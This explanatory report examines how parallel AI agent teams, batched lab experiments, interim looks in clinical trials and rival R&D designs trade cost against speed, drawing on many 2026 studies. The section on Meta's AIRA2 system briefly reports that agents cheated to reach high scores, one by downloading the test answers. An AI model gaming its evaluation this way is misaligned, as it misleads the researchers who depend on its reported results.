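The best of N attempts should score near the level that one attempt in N exceeds. The chance that a score is more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N). This formula somewhat overestimates the best score for realistic numbers of agents. It gives 2.1 standard deviations for ten agents and 3.0 for 100, compared with exact values of 1.5 and 2.5.

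In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had about 100 agents each write a program that classifies the nodes of a network. A single agent scored 52.1 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. The table uses the exact values.

| Agents | Expected best, normal scores | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| 10 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
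| 100 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| 1,000 | 90.3 | – |

Each row has ten times the throughput of the one before, but the successive gains are about 18, 11 and 9 points.

The law fails when the top end of the score distribution is far from normal. On a task to speed up a program for graphics processors, many agents' scores bunched just below 12. The law predicts a best score of 15.5 for 100 agents, but the measured best was 11.8.

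Extra attempts may also add little when agents all have the same ideas. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five recent machine learning papers, removed each paper's new method and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. On one task, a network had to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. More than 20 runs, with no contact between them, all combined small trainable additions to the network with a penalty for changing important weights. The methods had different names but were nearly interchangeable. Scores varied widely across the three runs in the main test, but even the best fell short of the strongest older method. Further attempts may carry out the same approach better without adding new ideas.

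### Ten teams of ten

Agents can also share results as they work. Wang and colleagues' main experiment compared three ways of using 100 agents: 100 working alone, ten separate teams of ten, and one team of 100. Agents in a team work on the same problem, each with its own copy of the files. They can post on a shared forum, and their instructions encourage them to report clear successes and failures there, with the exact change and the score. A team has no manager or assigned roles, and its score is the best that any member achieves.

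Agents had 12 hours for each of the 12 tasks, except one with a six-hour limit. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, including the two that the teams lost. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor.

| Task and measure | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams |
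|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, % of gaps filled | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Attention kernel, runs per millisecond | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Text-generation kernel, tokens per millisecond | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Network classification, 0–100 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Choosing which data to label, 0–1 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |

On average, the teams scored 27% higher than the lone agents, but only 12% higher when the proof task is excluded. Teams did badly on the text-generation kernel, where almost every attempt failed and agents had little to share.

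The best-of-N law explains why ten teams can beat 100 lone agents despite making only a tenth as many separate attempts. If the spread of scores stays the same, choosing from 10 attempts instead of 100 lowers the best score by about one standard deviation. On the network task, that loss is 11 points, but teams scored 27 points higher on average than lone agents. The law correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

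A single team of 100 agents produces only one result, so there is nothing to choose from. Ten teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. The single team also did worse than the best of 100 lone agents on two of those tasks. Average scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 to 100 members. However, there were only one or two runs of each team this large. The forum's index also listed only unread posts and the newest 100, so some of the decline may come from an unwieldy forum. Ten is not the best team size for every task, since two teams of 50 both got the maximum score on the network task.

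The advantage of teams also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model. Teams led at every budget on three tasks and tied with lone agents on three others. On the proof task, where Qwen teams had nearly tripled the score of lone Qwen agents, lone DeepSeek agents were about one point ahead of teams. A strong model may do well on its first attempt, leaving less room for sharing or repeated attempts to improve the result. Teamwork can also help weaker models catch up. On the proof task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, while five agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much more expensive model, scored 47.9 for the same total price.

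Adding agents helped more than giving one agent more time. On the network task, lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two lone agents averaged 57.6 after six hours, also a total of 12 agent-hours. A team of two averaged 57.4, so at that size the gain came from the second attempt, not from sharing.

### Copying, managers and roles

Sharing results spreads good solutions among agents, but it can also make them all work on the same one. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Splitting 100 agents into ten separate teams limits this copying, because a team that settles on a poor approach cannot influence the other nine. Seed sampling instead gives each reinforcement learning agent its own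 fixed random preferences, so that the agents explore differently.

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to the others and collected their reports. A manager could in principle prevent duplication by giving each agent different work, but the managed teams did worse than both teams with a forum and lone agents at every budget. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the 76.5 average for teams with a forum. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it.

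*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a leader with more success. The leader gives researchers different specialities and offers advice, but each researcher still works on the whole problem and can reject the advice. The leader passes supported findings to any researcher who might use them. It can send an unsolved problem to only one additional researcher, so that the whole team doesn't work on the same bug.

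Zhou and colleagues compared sharing with specialised roles to independent work and to sharing alone, using seven combinations of kernel task and language model. Sharing with specialised roles produced the fastest kernels every time, with running times 1.9 to 27.5% shorter than with independent work and 1.3 to 33.9% shorter than with sharing alone. These ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing without roles gave a kernel about 10% slower than independent work did. Sharing can therefore make results worse when nothing keeps the agents' approaches different.

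### Eight workers in machine learning competitions

Agents can also share solutions without talking to each other. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that keeps every solution found so far in a central database. Each worker is an agent with its own graphics processor (GPU). When a worker becomes free, the system gives it an existing solution, favouring those with high scores, and the worker writes and tests an improved version. The system then scores this version and adds it to the database. About 15% of the time, the system gives the worker two solutions to combine instead. As in asynchronous successive halving, no worker waits for another to finish.

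The test used 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. The table gives the average percentile that the system's solutions would have reached on the original leaderboards, with standard errors between 3.4 and 3.9 points.

| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
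| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight workers run about eight times as many experiments per hour as one. They did at least as well in three hours as one worker did in 24, so they reached that level in at most an eighth of the time. But after 24 and 72 hours, eight workers had not done measurably better than four, despite running twice as many experiments.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight workers. If P is the percentile, N the number of workers and t the time in hours, then

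P / (100 − P) = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1).

According to this formula, eight workers need only 4.3 hours to match what one worker achieves in 72. This 17-fold speed-up looks impossible, because one worker could carry out all eight workers' steps in turn and finish within 35 hours. The single worker probably used its time poorly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that it got stuck refining a narrow set of solutions, whereas the eight workers began with a more varied set.

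The formula also implies that the best number of workers for a fixed budget of C GPU-hours is about √(0.54C). With 24 GPU-hours, the best choice is four workers running for six hours each. With 192 GPU-hours, it is ten workers running for about 19 hours each. Doubling the budget therefore increases both the best number of workers and the best running time by a factor of about 1.4.

The formula is unreliable for much larger numbers of workers. It assumes that enough workers can reach the 100th percentile in any amount of time, however short. It implies that about 130,000 workers could achieve in one hour what eight achieved in 72, even though a single solution may take several hours to train. Even within the tested range, it predicts a gain of four points from going from four workers to eight after 24 hours, but the measured gain was 0.6.

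In the last row of the table, every attempt started from scratch. Eight workers improved quickly at first, then levelled off at about the result that one worker with a database reached after 72 hours. The best-of-N law predicts this flattening. The comparison probably overstates the value of sharing between workers, because workers starting from scratch also couldn't build on their own earlier attempts.

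Running more experiments also helps little if their scores are unreliable. When the agents scored their own solutions, instead of having the system test them on hidden data, eight workers reached only the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours. One worker with reliable scores did equally well. When scores are noisy, some solutions rank highest because of luck or a bug in the scoring code, and the system then builds on them.

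Agents can also get high scores by cheating. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, the system beat the best published result on 11, but a manual check found problems with five of those. In one case, the agent had downloaded the answers to the test questions.

### How much time do parallel agents save?

Research can speed up by much less than the increase in the number of agents. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) paired coding agents with real robots. Each agent wrote control or training code, tried it on its own robot and shared its code with the others. Going from one agent-robot pair to eight cut the time to master pushing a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two, and the time to learn to insert pins into holes from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many robots therefore made learning around 2.5 times as fast.

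One reason is that throughput did not rise eightfold either. Agents in larger teams spent more of their time summarising each other's work, so each robot was active for a smaller share of the time. The language models also processed more text per robot. Xiao and colleagues conclude that larger fleets get results sooner but require disproportionately more model use.

A better-known example, autoresearch, began with a single agent. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published it in March 2026. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model improves. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy said the next step was to have many agents collaborate asynchronously, like a research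 community.

SkyPilot, a company whose software launches computing jobs, gave one agent 16 GPUs for the same task. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 produced valid results. It typically ran 10 to 13 at a time, so it could test six model widths in one batch and see the trend across them. The model's prediction error fell from 1.003 to 0.974.

SkyPilot claims that this was nine times faster than using one GPU, which would have taken about 72 hours. But the 72 hours come from a simulation, not an actual run. They match the time needed for 720 experiments at ten per hour, so SkyPilot seems to have compared throughput and assumed that progress would follow. An agent that saw each result before choosing its next experiment might have needed fewer experiments, or more if it had got stuck making small changes one at a time, as SkyPilot suggests.

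The first 200 or so experiments reduced the error by 0.022, about three quarters of the total reduction, and the last 210 brought almost no improvement. The later gains are also hard to separate from a difference in hardware. Three of the 16 GPUs were a faster model that could fit more training into five minutes, which alone lowered the error by about 0.005, and the agent used these GPUs to confirm its best settings. After the first 420 experiments, the error fell by only 0.003, less than the hardware effect.

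Some agents manage parallel experiments poorly. Garikaparthi and colleagues let an agent based on GPT-5, an older model, start several training jobs at once and check on them later. Its main score averaged 13% of the published methods' scores, compared with 39% in ordinary runs. On one task, it started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. There were few of these runs, and all the jobs shared one GPU, so the results are better evidence of how well the agent coordinates work than of the value of extra hardware. SkyPilot's agent, which used a different model, kept 16 GPUs busy for most of a night.

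A fairer test of parallel work gives every arrangement the same budget. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four that worked separately and split the same amount of money. On a programming contest problem, the best score from the four agents was 21% higher than the single agent's, averaged over three runs. Much of this gain came from avoiding bad runs, since the best run with four agents was only 5% better than the best with one. The four agents also did better on two other optimisation tasks, but they gained nothing on a version of Karpathy's autoresearch.

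Parallel agents can save time even if they only match a single agent's result. If each agent spends money at the same rate, four agents use up the shared budget in about a quarter of the time one would take, so they would reach that result about four times as fast.

Both arrangements slowed down as the agents built up a long record of past attempts. Their edits became smaller, and they spent less effort on reasoning. Tan and colleagues found that deleting everything except the best solution and restarting from it helped. In one test on the contest problem, a team of four that could see each other's solutions had stopped making much progress. Another 30 attempts per agent improved its score by 1.4% if the agents kept their records and by 9.2% if they started afresh, and the fresh start cost about 40% less.

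## How much do a few large rounds speed up laboratory and clinical research?

An AI agent can test a change to a small language model in five minutes, but a trial of a new medicine may have to follow each patient for a year. When experiments are this slow, running fewer rounds saves a lot of time. Statisticians have calculated precisely how the number of rounds affects clinical trials, and a handful of rounds provides most of the benefit of checking after every patient. The evidence from laboratories is weaker, and the best-known recent study was not designed to measure the effect of running fewer rounds.

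### GPT-5 and protein synthesis

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had reduced the cost of making a protein by 40% in six rounds of experiments. The process, cell-free protein synthesis, combines DNA and other chemicals with the contents of broken-up cells (lysate). In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed the mixtures and robots in Boston prepared and incubated them, then measured how much of a fluorescent test protein they produced. Each plate had 384 small wells, enough for four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls.

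| Round | Plates | Mixtures | New in this round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no data or examples | Starting point |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 1 | Lower cost per litre, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, computer, earlier research, more detailed data, better DNA and lysate | Large improvement in both |
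| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs | Similar cost, much higher yield |

These rounds contain about 28,000 mixtures on 480 plates, while the headline figure of 36,000 covers more than 580 plates. Smith and colleagues' plot shows the best cost per gram falling after every round, but they give exact values only for the final mixtures. The cheapest of these cost $422 per gram in small tubes, compared with $698 for the previous best, which a group at Northwestern University had published in August 2025. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre, up from 2.39.

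Ginkgo's staff made important changes between rounds. In round 1, copies of the same mixture often gave very different yields, so the staff reformulated several stock solutions, which cut the typical variation from over 40% to 17%. They also bought the reagents that GPT-5 requested. Before round 4, which brought the largest improvement, they switched to a new DNA design and a better way of preparing lysate, and GPT-5 gained access to the internet and the Northwestern paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes it hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

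Part of the saving may come from the laboratory's protocol. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the Northwestern mixture, and Ginkgo's standard reaction used a sixth less lysate and about 40% less DNA. The published figures imply that the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and that lysate and DNA account for about four fifths of the drop. GPT-5's mixtures still had to produce a high yield with less of both ingredients.

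The study ran six rounds in six months, and the last three rounds took two months in total. A round therefore lasted about six weeks at first and three weeks later. Incubation usually took 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days of incubation if there were enough incubators to run each whole round at once. Smith and colleagues do not break down the remaining time, but better planning and automation could in principle shorten most of it.

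The results come from a single test protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, a standard gel test detected only six of them. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, notes that the preprint had not been peer reviewed and that the $422 covers the ingredients, not the full cost of manufacturing. The comparison with Northwestern uses that group's published figures instead of a side-by-side test.

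Nobody ran the same search another way, which is the main limitation on what this result can show about rounds. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many parallel hypotheses. He may be right, but testing this would require a second search with the same number of mixtures and either more rounds or a simpler method of choosing the mixtures.

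### Batch size against number of rounds

Such comparisons are much cheaper on a computer, where researchers can replay recorded experiments or simulate new ones. *tidyHEBO* (2026) tested a Bayesian optimisation method on a set of benchmark tasks, choosing experiments either one at a time or several at once. Compared with choosing one at a time, the method's median score was 9% worse with batches of up to two, 10% worse with up to four, 25% worse with up to eight and 34% worse with up to 16. Batches of two or four gave the best balance between fewer rounds and good performance.

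*TRACE* (2026) found no clear penalty from larger batches in a search for new molecules. It divided 1,000 simulated evaluations into batches of 5, 10, 25 or 40, so the number of rounds ranged from 200 down to 25. The best molecule found was about equally good at every batch size, although five runs per size were too few to detect small differences. *ChemBOMAS* (2025) also found that varying the batch size up to eightfold had little effect on the best result on chemical-reaction data.

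The findings may differ because *tidyHEBO* scores progress throughout the search, whereas *TRACE* measures only the final result. A search with large batches can be behind for much of the time and still catch up by the end. Searches in *TRACE* also had 25 rounds even when batches were largest, four times as many rounds as GPT-5 had.

The closest parallel to the GPT-5 study comes from outside the laboratory. In *Agentic LLM Compilation of Adaptive Sampling Policies for Low-Power IoT Sensing*, two language models designed rules for when a battery-powered sensor should take measurements. Each run tested 108 rules in simulation, spread over nine, six or four rounds. The average score was 82.3 with nine rounds and 82.9 with either six or four. Repeating the nine-round runs a month later changed the scores by 0.3 to 0.4, so the small advantage of fewer rounds may be noise, but at this scale using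 fewer rounds did not visibly lower the scores.

*Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026), a study of gene-perturbation data, varied the schedule more widely. On one task with a budget of 2,048 tests, it ran an initial 128 and divided the rest into anywhere from 120 rounds of 16 to 15 rounds of 128. On a larger task, the paper's own method ranked in the top two of five at every batch size. That ranking helps someone choose a method, but it could have stayed the same even if all five methods performed worse with fewer rounds.

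Giving up feedback entirely can greatly increase the number of experiments needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a simulation, based on data from a robot that makes palladium films, in which an adaptive search took 100 steps to match the result of 10,000 random samples. A single large round of random experiments would have needed about 100 times as many films to do equally well.

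### Interim looks in clinical trials

Clinical researchers have long used group-sequential trials to learn in a few rounds. They analyse the results at several planned points and stop early if the answer is already clear. Each analysis before the last is called an interim look.

Each extra analysis of a trial's accumulating data raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers analyse the data five times at equal intervals and apply the usual 5% threshold each time, the overall false-positive rate rises to about 14%. They therefore need stricter thresholds, called stopping boundaries, and should set out their method in the trial protocol beforehand, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials.

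These boundaries apply to the z-score, which is the observed difference between treatments divided by its standard error. A trial with one analysis usually requires a z-score of 1.96. With three analyses, Pocock's boundary requires 2.29 each time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires 3.47 at the first analysis, 2.45 at the second and 2.00 at the third. A trial using it therefore stops at the first analysis only if the evidence is overwhelming, but its final threshold is almost the same as for a trial with one analysis.

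*Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an example of an O'Brien–Fleming design with three analyses. If a trial with one analysis would need 1,000 patients, the three analyses come after 339, 677 and 1,016 patients. If the treatment works as well as the planners assumed, the trial has a 6% chance of stopping at the first analysis and a 53% chance of stopping at the second. It needs 799 patients on average, 20% fewer than the trial with one analysis.

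Many trials also stop when a treatment looks unlikely to succeed, so they enroll fewer patients when it doesn't work. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, calculated the smallest possible average size of trials with both kinds of stopping. Each of his figures is an average of the size when the treatment has no effect and the size when it has the planned effect. The false-positive rate is 2.5%, and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting the planned effect. The last row uses Wald's formulas for a test with continuous checking of the data.

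| Analyses, including the last | Average size, % of fixed trial | Maximum size, % of fixed trial | Share of continuous saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 73.0 | 113 | 53% |
| 3 | 65.0 | 123 | 68% |
| 5 | 58.8 | 138 | 80% |
| 10 | 54.2 | 160 | 89% |
| 20 | 51.7 | 180 | 94% |
| Continuous | 49 | no limit | 100% |

A single interim analysis achieves over half the reduction in average trial size that continuous monitoring would, and four achieve 80%. As in bandit problems, the first few rounds matter most. But each added analysis increases the maximum trial size, so planners must be ready to recruit more patients if the trial doesn't stop early. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) therefore recommends using the fewest analyses that bring the average size close to the lowest achievable.

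With conventional boundaries, the savings are smaller. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) reports a typical reduction of about 15% for O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) reports savings of 8 to 34% when the treatment works, and finds that using more than three interim looks saves at most another 1.8%.

*Adaptive designs in critical care trials* simulated two large critical-care trials with different numbers of interim analyses. When the treatment worked, one interim analysis reduced the average sample size by about 12 to 27%, and nine reduced it by 27 to 53% for most designs. But more analyses also increased the chance of stopping early with the wrong answer.

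Early stopping can make a trial shorter as well as reduce the number of patients it needs. *A simulated sequential analysis based on data from two MRC trials* (Donaldson and colleagues, 1993) reanalysed a British trial of treatments for small-cell lung cancer as if researchers had monitored it sequentially. The trial would have stopped after 24 months with 94 patients, instead of running for 72 months with 151.

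### When outcomes take months

An interim look can reduce the number of patients recruited only if the outcomes arrive before recruitment ends. Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency*, give the example of a trial that recruits eight patients a month and measures their outcomes after a year. Its first look uses the outcomes of 66 patients. By the time the last of those outcomes arrives, the trial has recruited another 96 patients.

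Mukherjee and colleagues found that a trial loses at least half the expected saving in patients from interim analyses when follow-up takes more than a quarter of the recruitment period. Adding more analyses doesn't solve this, because each one has to wait for its own outcomes. When delays are long, it may be better to do fewer analyses and start them later.

In one schizophrenia trial, interim analyses could not reduce the number of patients recruited. The researchers planned to recruit 220 people in seven months and measure their symptoms after 24 weeks, or about six months. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed three analyses with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. The first would use 74 patients, but recruitment would finish before their outcomes were known. A trial with no interim analyses would have needed only 214 people.

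The looks could still give an earlier answer. For steady recruitment, Mukherjee and colleagues calculate

expected duration = follow-up time + recruitment period × (average patients needed for a decision / maximum patients).

The schizophrenia trial needs an average of 166 patients to reach a decision, so it takes 6 + 7 × 166/220 = 11.3 months. Without interim looks, it would take 12.8 months. Interim looks reduce the number of patients needed by 23% but the duration by only 12%, because they don't shorten follow-up.

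The researchers could enroll fewer patients by pausing recruitment until the outcomes arrive. Each pause would last about six months, so two pauses could nearly double the length of the trial.

### How far can AI shorten the waiting?

Automation can shorten experiment design, sample handling and data analysis, but it does not directly speed up cell growth, incubation or disease progression. The time these biological processes take sets a minimum length for each round.

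Optimists argue that researchers can often replace a slow biological system with a faster one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated cycles of experiments as the bottleneck in much of life science. Cell-free synthesis speeds up these cycles because researchers don't have to grow a new batch of living cells to test each idea, and they can get results the same day. If AI helps researchers find more substitutes like this, it could reduce biological waiting time as well as office and laboratory work.

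Results from a fast substitute may not hold in the system that matters. Among the six best mixtures in the GPT-5 study, the one with the highest average yield in the plates came fifth in the tubes, and the one that was cheapest in the tubes had the lowest yield in the plates. The plate measurements were noisy, and six mixtures are too few to measure how well one format predicts the other. But both formats used the same reaction and differed mainly in shape and oxygen supply, whereas a cell culture differs from a patient in far more ways. For a medicine meant to improve symptoms at six months, researchers still have to wait six months unless an earlier measurement reliably predicts the result.

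The possible gain therefore varies greatly between fields. If only incubation took time, the six rounds of protein experiments would take five days instead of six months, about 36 times faster. If the schizophrenia trial could recruit all its patients on the first day and analyse the results instantly, it would take six months instead of 12.8 months, about half as long.

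## When does it pay to start a stage before the previous one has reported?

A company waiting a year for the results of a drug trial can build the factory in the meantime, although the money is wasted if the drug fails. It can also test several rival drugs at once, so that one failure doesn't send it back to the beginning. Both strategies spend money to save time. Testing rivals wastes the work on every candidate that loses, while overlapping the stages of a single candidate wastes the later stage if the earlier one turns up a problem.

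### Several rival designs at once

Much of the economics of rival designs comes from weapons-development studies at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) argued that parallel projects make the most sense when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

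Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and the test shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force tests one or more prototypes and then develops a good design if it has found one.

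With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6² = 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, and the second prototype saves $2 million on average. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month of development, the value Nelson put on delay.

| Plan | Expected cost, $ million | Expected time, months | Cost including delay, $ million |
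|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to 3, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Scherer added the last row because Nelson had not considered testing a second prototype only if the first proved poor. That plan is the cheapest and slowest in the table. Building three prototypes at once costs $10.4 million more and saves 19 months, so it is the better of the two if each month saved is worth more than about $540,000.

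Plans can also mix the two approaches by testing a few designs at a time. Scherer found that these mixed plans earn higher profits, but that allowing more than two rounds of tests adds little. Similarly, the first few rounds bring most of the benefit in bandit problems.

The atomic bomb project shows why it can be a mistake to pick a winner early. In 1942 the US authorities were supporting five methods of producing bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but they proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities cancelled the planned plant 11 months later. The other four methods went into production.

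### Which design to test first, and how many

When a developer can run only one project at a time, the project worth most on its own is not always the right one to start with. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a company with two possible ways to make a product more cheaply. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, which makes the whole search worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. This is because a success with omega ends the search, and after a failure alpha is still available.

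Weitzman's rule gives each project a reservation price, the guaranteed payoff that would make the developer indifferent between accepting it and trying the project. Here it is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The developer tries the project with the highest reservation price next, and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation prices of all the remaining projects. A project's worst outcomes don't affect its place in the order, since the developer can fall back on another option.

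The model leaves out parallel search. In this example, developing both processes at once would be worth about 55.9, so the company would lose very little by doing that instead of deciding which to develop first.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out how many designs to test in each round. In their basic model, exactly one design is the best, and testing a design shows for certain whether it is that one. Each test has a fixed cost, and each round adds a fixed cost of delay. Suppose there are 100 equally likely designs, a test costs $1,000 and a round of waiting costs $10,000. Their formula gives rounds of 40, 30, 20 and 10 tests, stopping after the round that finds the best design. This takes 65 tests and two rounds on average, and costs $85,000. Testing everything at once would cost $110,000, and testing one design at a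 time would cost about $556,000 on average. If a round of waiting cost $100,000 instead, testing everything at once would be cheapest.

These rounds get smaller, whereas in one of Scherer's examples they get larger. Each of his projects has a 5% chance of success, and the developer wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. The rounds grow because the developer gains nothing by finishing before the deadline, so it can save money by starting small and hoping for an early success. In Loch and colleagues' model, every round of waiting costs money, which favours a large first round.

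Larger rounds therefore make more sense when tests are cheaper, and smaller rounds when results come back faster. Loch and colleagues report that drug companies used to make and test perhaps five to ten compounds at a time, and moved to hundreds or thousands when automation cut the cost of each. Car makers' new prototyping methods also cut the waiting time to almost nothing, so it can make sense to test designs one after another again.

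The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. A 1999 draft of the same paper concluded that test errors make parallel testing more attractive, because a developer learns less from each result and so loses less by not waiting for it. The published version concludes that errors make parallel testing less attractive.

### Overlapping the stages of one design

A team working on a single design must decide whether to start the next stage on preliminary information. In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (1997), Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney rejected the common advice to overlap stages as much as possible, because careless overlap can raise costs and make the product worse. They applied their model to the development of pagers and car doors.

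Their framework uses two properties of the stages, which *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* illustrates with a mould for a manufactured part. The first is how the upstream information changes over time. In this example, that information is the part's design, and if its dimensions settle early, a toolmaker can safely start cutting the mould before the designers have finished. The second is how much downstream work a change would cause. A small adjustment to the mould may take a day, but a new shape may mean remaking it.

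A simple rule combines these considerations. Let p be the probability that the earlier stage succeeds without any change that affects the later one, B the value of the time saved, and C the cost of the later stage. If the earlier stage succeeds, the developer would have paid for the later stage anyway, so overlapping only brings the spending forward. If it fails, the developer loses C. Overlapping therefore pays when

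p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

Suppose overlap would save 12 months, each month is worth $20 million and the later stage costs $100 million. B is then $240 million, and the threshold is 100/340, or 29%. The developer should start early if the earlier stage's chance of success is above 29%, even if it is more likely to fail than to succeed. If a month were worth only $5 million, the threshold would rise to 63%.

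A failure can also cost more or less than the stage. If the developer could reuse three quarters of the work, the loss would be $25 million and the threshold about 9%. If fixing the finished work cost three times as much as the stage, the threshold would be 56%. The rule leaves out interest on money spent early and assumes the developer can survive the loss. A small company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 million needs better odds.

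The developer can also wait for part of the information. Suppose the chance of success is 25%, just below the threshold, so starting at once would lose $15 million on average. Halfway through the earlier stage, the developer gets a preliminary result that is right 80% of the time. This result has the same role as an interim look in a group-sequential trial. A favourable result raises the chance of success to 57%. Starting at that point saves only six months, which raises the threshold to 45%, but the chance of success is now above it. A plan to start only after a favourable result gains $9 million on average. If the initial chance of success were 50%, starting at once would be better, because it would gain $70 million on average, compared with $38 million from waiting.

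### COVID-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, the fastest vaccine programme so far, used both strategies. The US government announced this partnership between its health and defence departments in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says the programme chose candidates that used different mechanisms to provoke an immune response. If one mechanism proved flawed, candidates that used the others could still succeed.

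The stages of each candidate's development also overlapped. GAO says vaccine development traditionally takes about ten years or longer, from exploratory work through animal studies and three phases of human trials to large-scale manufacturing and regulatory review. For the COVID-19 vaccines, GAO found that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. But the United States did not vaccinate the public until large trials had shown that a vaccine worked. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after development began.

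Using both strategies together is expensive, because every candidate needs its own production line before anyone knows which will work. Suppose there are five candidates, each with an independent 20% chance of success, and a line costs $100 million. If all five lines are built early, four will probably go to waste. Building the first line early pays if the time saved is worth more than $400 million. The fifth line is useful only if the other four candidates all fail, so it pays only if the time saved is worth more than about $1.1 billion.

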